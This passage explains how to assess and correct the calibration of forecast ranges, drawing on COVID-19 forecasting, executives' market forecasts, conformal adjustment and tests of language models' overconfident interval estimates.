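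For a calibrated forecaster, a tenth of the outcomes should fall below her 10% quantiles, another tenth between her 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. A ten-bar histogram of her PIT values should therefore be roughly flat. The table shows what happens when forecasts follow a normal curve with the right centre but the wrong standard deviation.

| Bar of the histogram | Forecast half as spread out as it should be | Calibrated | Forecast twice as spread out as it should be |
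|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th, each | 26% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2nd and 9th, each | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| 3rd and 8th, each | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 4th and 7th, each | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 5th and 6th, each | 5% | 10% | 19% |

Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and forecasts that are too wide produce a hump. An upward slope to the right means outcomes tended to be higher than forecast, and a downward slope means they tended to be lower. Bracher and colleagues label these two slopes the other way round, so it helps to work out the direction from the definition.

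The same method works with a few quantiles. If a forecaster gives 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, the six intervals they create should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. An outcome that exactly equals a quantile, which is common for small counts, can count as half an outcome in the interval on each side.

A flat histogram is necessary for a good forecaster but doesn't prove that she is one. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a normal curve centred on that number. Four forecasters produced essentially flat histograms:

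| How the forecaster works | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the current state and gives the right distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hands each forecast to one of three flawed students at random | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Mixes the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the current state and gives the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

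The second forecaster's forecasts come from three students. One always forecasts too low, one always forecasts too high, and one gives a distribution that is too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors almost cancel in the histogram. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, ranks all four forecasters correctly.

### As sharp as possible, but calibrated

The last forecaster in the table is calibrated but could be much sharper. Her ranges are 41% wider than the first forecaster's because she ignores useful information. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend checking sharpness as well as calibration, particularly when ranking forecasters.

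Average sharpness can also mislead, as it did for the 95% ranges that were too narrow in volatile periods. Gneiting and colleagues show that even a flat histogram doesn't rule this out. Comparing sharpness is much safer if the ranges have to be calibrated separately in calm and volatile periods.

The interval score rewards ranges that are narrow and contain the truth. It adds together the range's width, a penalty for overshooting (when the truth lies below the range) and a penalty for undershooting (when it lies above). Looking at these parts separately helps to diagnose a bad score.

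Suppose four forecasters give 90% ranges for a hospital's daily emergency admissions, which vary around a long-run average with a standard deviation of 24. One forecaster knows only that average and standard deviation. The other three study each day's circumstances and could predict admissions with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. All errors are normally distributed.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Width | Overshooting penalty | Undershooting penalty | Expected score |
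|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the long-run pattern | 90% | 79.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 99.0 |
| Well informed, but ranges too narrow | 68% | 19.7 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 53.9 |
| Well informed, but ranges centred 8 too high | 79% | 32.9 | 22.2 | 0.5 | 55.6 |
| Well informed and calibrated | 90% | 32.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 41.3 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has by far the worst score. The second misses more than three times as often as she should, but she scores better because she knows much more. Even her misses tend to be small compared with the width of the first forecaster's ranges.

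Her score is better, but her ranges are too narrow for their stated level. A hospital that staffed for the top of her range, expecting to be short on 5% of days, would be short on 16%. It should use her forecasts, but only after widening the ranges. The third forecaster has almost the same score as the second, but her ranges are wide enough, and she should instead lower them by eight admissions. The total score alone isn't enough to tell which correction each forecaster needs.

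Real forecasts show the same conflict. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A simple method started from the latest wind speed and estimated its uncertainty from recent errors. Its 50% and 90% ranges contained the actual speed 50.9% and 89.2% of the time. A more elaborate method, which also used readings from other weather stations, was slightly further off at both levels, at 51.2% and 88.4%. But its 90% ranges were 29% narrower on average, and its CRPS was better in all seven months of the test.

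A hit rate can also be too high without hurting the score much. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' week-ahead forecasts for the 2016–17 US flu season. One model's 80% ranges contained 88% of the outcomes and the other's contained all of them. The second model scored better, even though its hit rate was further from 80%, because its ranges missed less often and were similar in width to the first model's.

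### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

One of the largest public tests of ranges began in April 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts every week, before anyone knew the outcomes. The Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

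Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed forecasts of weekly deaths made over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They included 28 models that submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks, and calculated hit rates across the 50 states for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

Two of the models came from the Hub itself. The baseline used the latest week's deaths as its median for every future week and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes. The ensemble combined the forecasts of all eligible models at each quantile, using the average for the first few weeks and the median after that.

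The table shows some of the results. The last column compares each model's weighted interval score with the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts the model made. Lower is better.

| Model | Hit rate of 50% ranges | Hit rate of 95% ranges | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 47% | 86% | 0.64 |
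| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |

All 28 models' 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The median hit rate was 79% for the 95% ranges and 41% for the 50% ranges. These were mostly computer models built by specialists, so overprecision is not limited to people who give ranges from memory.

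The baseline was much better calibrated than USC-SI_kJalpha but scored worse, like the forecaster who knew only the hospital's long-run pattern. The ranges in the last row contained the truth about as often as the baseline's, but their score was more than three times as bad. Hit rates can mislead in this way because they don't measure how wide the ranges are or how far they miss.

The combined forecast was the only one within five points of the stated level for both kinds of range. It had the best overall score and beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half of the models for more than three-quarters of its individual forecasts, though it ranked first less often than any other model. The median discards extreme answers, so it rarely comes first or does very badly. Its lead over the best single models was small, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those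 would be.

The averages hide how the forecasts performed when they mattered most. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of the severe waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained it at least 95% of the time, but the ranges were very wide.

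Choosing the waves afterwards makes this comparison somewhat unfair. A forecaster can't know that a wave is coming, and a test that covered only sudden changes would favour a model that predicted one every week. But the misses also show that the number of forecasts is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If the more than 14,000 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the combined forecast's hit rate would be about a quarter of a percentage point. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring states had their waves at the same time.

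Forecasts of reported cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. No team's 50% ranges contained the outcome more than 36% of the time, whether for counties, states or the whole country. As cases surged in the winter of 2020 and again with the Delta and Omicron variants, the share of outcomes inside the 95% ranges fell below 50%. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the outcomes fell outside the combined forecast's 95% ranges in most places, even one week ahead.

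Deaths were probably easier to predict because they follow cases by several weeks, and most death models could use the latest case numbers. Case forecasters had no such early signal. When cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline beat most teams because its ranges were wider, even though it always predicted no change.

One team, LNQ-ens1, achieved hit rates of at least 90% for its 95% ranges at every geographic scale. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record omits some of the hardest weeks.

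Forecast ranges were still too narrow after the first years of the pandemic. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports on a similar project for flu hospital admissions. In the first season, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. In the second, the figures were 86% and 78%.

### Financial executives and the stock market

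Executives' stock market forecasts have a worse record. In *Managerial miscalibration*, 36% of their 80% ranges contained the actual return. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, even though the study's ten years include only ten separate one-year returns. A calibrated forecaster who gave ten 80% ranges would get four or fewer right less than 1% of the time.

In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) analysed a longer record of 14,800 forecasts by chief financial officers over 12 years. The executives forecast the one-year return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Their best guesses were neither too high nor too low on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. Like the second hospital forecaster, they needed to widen their ranges rather than move them.

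Many of the executives took part repeatedly, so the researchers could see whether they learned from their misses. Boutros and colleagues found that executives widened their ranges after the market's return fell outside them. The average change was about 7.5 percentage points, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Benefits Canada, but the ranges needed to widen by a further 23.1 points to be calibrated. The executives made only about a quarter of the necessary correction, and even those with the longest track records did not become calibrated.

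## Correcting ranges from a track record

When forecasters don't widen their own ranges enough, someone else can widen them further. The executives' 80% ranges contained the market's return only 36% of the time. Under a normal curve, a range that holds 36% of the probability extends 0.47 standard deviations on either side of its centre, while an 80% range extends 1.28. An analyst who knew this record could multiply the width of the executives' next ranges by 1.28/0.47, or about 2.7.

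This works only if the next ranges are too narrow by about the same proportion as the earlier ones.

### Multiplying the width

Forecasters can also correct their own ranges. An editor might write down a range that feels reasonable, without worrying about its exact confidence level, and then widen it by the amount an average person would need. If she already allowed for overconfidence when she wrote down the first range, she will make the same correction twice.

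Alpert and Raiffa's students are a rough guide to how well the average person sets ranges. Their 50% ranges contained 33% of the true values. Under a normal curve, 33% of the probability lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the centre and 50% lies within 0.67, so their ranges needed to be 0.67/0.43 = 1.56 times as wide, or about 1.5 for mental arithmetic. Tripling the widened range turns it from a 50% range into a 95% range.

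For sales, costs and other positive quantities, the editor should widen the range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose her first range for a novel's sales is 2,000 to 50,000 copies. Making it 1.5 times as wide on the ordinary scale gives −10,000 to 62,000, but sales can't be negative. On the logarithmic scale, the centre is 10,000 and each end is a factor of 5 away. Making the range 1.5 times as wide changes that factor to 5^1.5, or about 11.2, so the new range is about 900 to 112,000 copies.

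The right multiplier depends on the stated confidence level. The same students' 98% ranges contained 61% of the true values, so they needed a multiplier of 2.7. Multiplying them by 1.5 would have raised the hit rate only to about 80%.

The multiplier also depends on the shape of the errors, especially at high confidence levels. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has much fatter tails. If errors follow it, going from a 33% range to a 50% range takes a multiplier of 1.75, close to the normal curve's 1.56. But going from 50% to 95% takes 12.7 instead of 2.9, and a 50% range that is tripled contains only 80% of outcomes.

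*TEMPER* (2026), a paper on a time-series forecasting model, reports a small test of multipliers for the width of the model's ranges. The model's 90% ranges contained 13 of 24 outcomes. At 1.5 times the width they contained 19, and at twice the width, 22. Doubling the width also cut the interval score by about half. However, the test used the same 24 outcomes for every multiplier, so choosing a multiplier of two benefits from hindsight. With so few outcomes, even a calibrated model's hit rate would typically differ from 90% by six percentage points.

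### Rescaling to a common level

For ranges from the four-step method, which come with different confidence levels, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* gives a simple conversion formula. If an expert's best guess is B, her lowest and highest values are L and U, her confidence is C and the analyst wants level S, the new limits are:

- lower: B − (B − L) × S/C
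- upper: B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 60 and she is 60% sure that the truth lies between 40 and 90. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or 1.33. The new range is 33 to 100.

Under a normal curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations from the centre and a 60% range extends 0.84, so the distances should be multiplied by 1.52. Doing this on each side gives a range of about 30 to 106. The formula's "80% range" would hold only 74% of the probability.

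| Expert's confidence | Level wanted | Multiplier in the formula | Multiplier under a normal curve | Probability inside the formula's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.80 | 2.44 | 78% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 1.52 | 74% |
| 70% | 90% | 1.29 | 1.59 | 82% |
| 95% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 90% |

The last row shows the opposite error. When an expert is surer than the analyst needs, the formula shrinks her range too little.

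The formula would be exact if the expert spread her probability evenly on each side of her best guess. An even spread gives no probability to values beyond some limit on each side. In the example, raising the level to 100% gives a range of 27 to 110, and few experts who are 60% sure of 40 to 90 would call every value outside that wider range impossible.

The guide uses the formula because it is easy to explain and needs few assumptions about the shape of a belief. The rescaled ranges mainly help experts compare answers during a discussion, and the guide reports that fitting a curve instead made little difference to the graphs or the conversation. It also cuts off any part of a range that falls outside the possible values, and encourages experts to change their answers if the rescaled range doesn't match their beliefs. These are good reasons to use the formula in a discussion, but weaker reasons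 to use its output in a risk calculation.

Rescaling also assumes that experts' stated confidence is accurate. If an expert's 60% ranges contain the truth 45% of the time, converting them to 80% leaves them too narrow. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people estimated quantities such as the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first answers, rescaled to 80%, had a median hit rate of 69%. If people were typically 60% to 70% confident, the formula could account for about four to six points of the 11-point shortfall.

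### Conformal adjustment

Conformal prediction replaces the normal curve with the forecaster's own past misses. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe a common version, the split-conformal method. For a 90% range, it works like this:

1. Collect past ranges whose true values are now known.
2. For each one, measure how far the truth fell outside the range. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
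3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounding the position up.
4. Move both ends of the new range outwards by that amount.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past "90% ranges" for daily admissions. Thirteen contained the true number, so their misses count as zero or negative. The other six missed by 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 admissions. When all 19 values are sorted from smallest to largest, the correction is the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, which is 12. A new range of 180 to 210 is therefore widened by 12 at each end, to 168 to 222. If the past ranges had been too wide, the 18th value would have been negative, and the same step would have narrowed the new range.

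The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the new range contains the truth. Including the new case, there are 20 misses, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 past misses. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the original ranges, though bad ranges will end up very wide.

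The method needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% range, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the required position is past the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide range keeps the guarantee.

The guarantee also requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. An epidemic breaks this condition, because misses from quiet months are a poor guide to misses in the first week of an outbreak.

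Some methods use only recent errors to keep up with such changes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that recalculates its corrections every hour from about 14 days of errors. It uses only errors from periods when the data centre was doing the same kind of work, or all the errors from those 14 days if fewer than 200 match. It corrects each quantile separately, so it can move a range up or down as well as widen it. But it still needs errors from the new conditions before it can adapt to them.

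Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose the hospital gives ranges of the same width every day, but its forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 10 on ordinary days and 30 on holidays, which make up a fifth of the record. With enough data, the adjusted ranges will extend about 24 admissions on either side of the forecast. They will contain the actual number 90% of the time overall, but 98% of the time on ordinary days and only 57% on holidays.

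*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) shows a milder version of this problem. After conformal adjustment, 90% ranges for several simulated physical systems had hit rates close to 90% at most locations. In one system, though, the hit rate was about 95% in a band across the middle.

The hospital could calculate a separate adjustment for holidays, if it has enough of them on record. It could also measure each miss relative to the width of the range, so that wider ranges get larger adjustments. That helps only if the forecaster gives wider ranges when she knows less.

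### Testing the corrections on language models

Language models suit these methods because they can quickly answer hundreds of similar questions. Epstein and colleagues tested three small commercial models on FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from a school science contest, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the answer to the pennies question is 10^13. The researchers used 500 questions to calculate the adjustments and another 500 to test them.

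The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Conformal adjustment brought the hit rates close to the stated levels. It also reduced the interval score by an average of 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges.

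The adjusted ranges may still have been of little use. GPT-4o-mini's average score for 99% ranges fell from 238 to 109, so width and penalties still added up to an average of 109 powers of ten per question. Either the ranges were enormous or the few remaining misses were enormously far off. The method also adds the same number of powers of ten to every range, whether the question is about the force on a tennis ball or the weight of all the ants on Earth.

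Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if each answer used only a random slice of their full distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range drawn from it holds 64% and a 90% range holds 59%, which would explain why the stated level makes so little difference. The theory also implies a correction that needs no past outcomes. An analyst could ask for a 99% range many times, then take the 0.5% quantile of the lower limits and the 99.5% quantile of the upper limits. If the theory is right, these approach the limits of the full distribution as the number of answers grows. The full distribution could still be wrong, and the analyst would need true answers to check it.

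Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, adjusted each range in proportion to its width. They asked eleven models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. For each past answer, the researchers divided the error of the best guess by the width of the range. They then multiplied a high quantile of these ratios by the width of each new range, and made the corrected range extend that far on either side of the best guess. This brought most hit rates close to 95%.

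The researchers treated each set of 100 questions separately and used 30% of the answers for calibration, so each adjustment depended on only 30 past answers. For a 95% target, the method ranks the past misses, relative to their ranges, from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.95 × 31, rounded up, which is the 30th. The width of every adjusted range in a set therefore depends on the single worst relative miss.

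Forecasts are a better test of uncertainty than known statistics, because a model can't have memorised the answers. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions based on news articles, such as how large the 2025 silver shortage would be. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. No model's 90% ranges contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst at 61.5%.

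The models tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger, but not wide enough. Most had hit rates above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. The average hit rate also fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, probably because harder questions led to more searches. An analyst knows the number of searches before the outcome, so she could calculate a separate adjustment for each search count. She doesn't yet know the size of the true value, but could group questions by the model's best guess instead.

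Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow, at least when they estimate cause and effect from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated data with known true effects. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value in 39% of 2,231 answers. The hit rate was 79% with clean data but 29% with very noisy measurements. Most of the failed analyses used standard statistical methods to calculate the range, so using an accepted formula does not prevent overprecision.

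In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow. These ranges would have needed to be a median of 2.7 times as wide to contain the truth. The median was 1.8 for GLM 5.3 but between 6 and 8 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B. In another 27% of the misses, the estimate itself was well off, and the median widening needed was 7.1 times. Widening is a poor remedy for these misses because the range is in the wrong place.

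The multiplier that a normal curve implies varies widely across all these tests:

| Forecasters | Stated level | Hit rate | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's students | 50% | 33% | 1.6 |
| The same students | 98% | 61% | 2.7 |
| Executives | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Three small models (Epstein and colleagues) | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Best of 11 models (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
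| Worst of 11 models (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Twelve models (Leban and colleagues) | 95% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Highest hit rate (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Lowest hit rate (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 9% | 17 |

A multiplier of 1.5 would have been too small in all but one of these tests of language models.

A single correction can even go in the wrong direction for some questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also estimated the chance that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the actual chance from official life tables. For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34%, but the actual chance was 10%. On easy versions of the task, the models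 tended to be underconfident. An average correction would therefore widen ranges that were already wide enough on easy questions and leave ranges on hard questions too narrow.

This pattern was much weaker for the five models sold as reasoning models. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as their 54.2% chance of being right, so on average they needed no correction for this task.

### When the forecaster knows about the correction

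All these corrections assume that the forecaster keeps producing ranges in the same way, but someone who knows about a correction may change her answers. Suppose a forecaster's honest 90% range is 83.6 to 116.4, and she learns that an analyst will make her range 1.5 times as wide before scoring it. Her best answer is then about 89 to 111, because the analyst's correction will widen it back to her honest range.

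The final range is correct, but the one she reported has only a 73% chance of containing the truth. Anyone who used her ranges without the correction would think she was overconfident. If she hears that people's ranges are too narrow and widens hers, and the analyst then widens them again, the final ranges will be too wide.

The analyst can reduce both problems by scoring the range the forecaster gave, which leaves the forecaster no reason to offset the correction. She should also recalculate the correction from recent ranges. In the Great Barrier Reef study, the organisers instead told participants that the rescaled ranges would be scored, and let them revise their answers after seeing the effect of the rescaling.

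A language model is unlikely to offset a correction it hasn't been shown, but its ranges can change with the wording of the question. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 75% when told to give a 90% range and 68% when given no level. An analyst should therefore recalculate the correction after changing the instructions or switching to a new version of the model.

### Training with feedback

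Training aims to improve the ranges forecasters give in the first place. Alpert and Raiffa's feedback cut their students' misses on 98% ranges from 39% to 23%. Assuming a normal curve, the multiplier needed to correct the students' ranges fell from 2.7 to 1.9, so even after training the ranges were only about half as wide as they should have been.

After forecasters have been trained, an analyst needs a new track record to correct their ranges. Applying the old multiplier of 2.7 to the trained students' ranges would have made them about 40% too wide.

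Fast feedback may help explain why weather forecasters are better calibrated than executives. Weather forecasters learn the outcome the next day and can adjust hundreds of times a year, while an executive who forecasts one-year returns waits a year for each result. Practice questions like Greenberg's also give quick feedback, but forecasters who learn to give good ranges for trivia may still give poor ones in their own field.

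Feedback can also come from other people before anyone knows the outcome. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 45 people changed at least one range after seeing their group's answers and discussing them by email. Of these, 25 improved their hit rate, 12 stayed the same and 8 got worse. The median hit rate of the groups' combined 80% ranges rose from 69% to 77%, which is one more hit in 13 questions.

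The typical width of the ranges stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from shifting the ranges, which a multiplier can't do. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from answering a second time.
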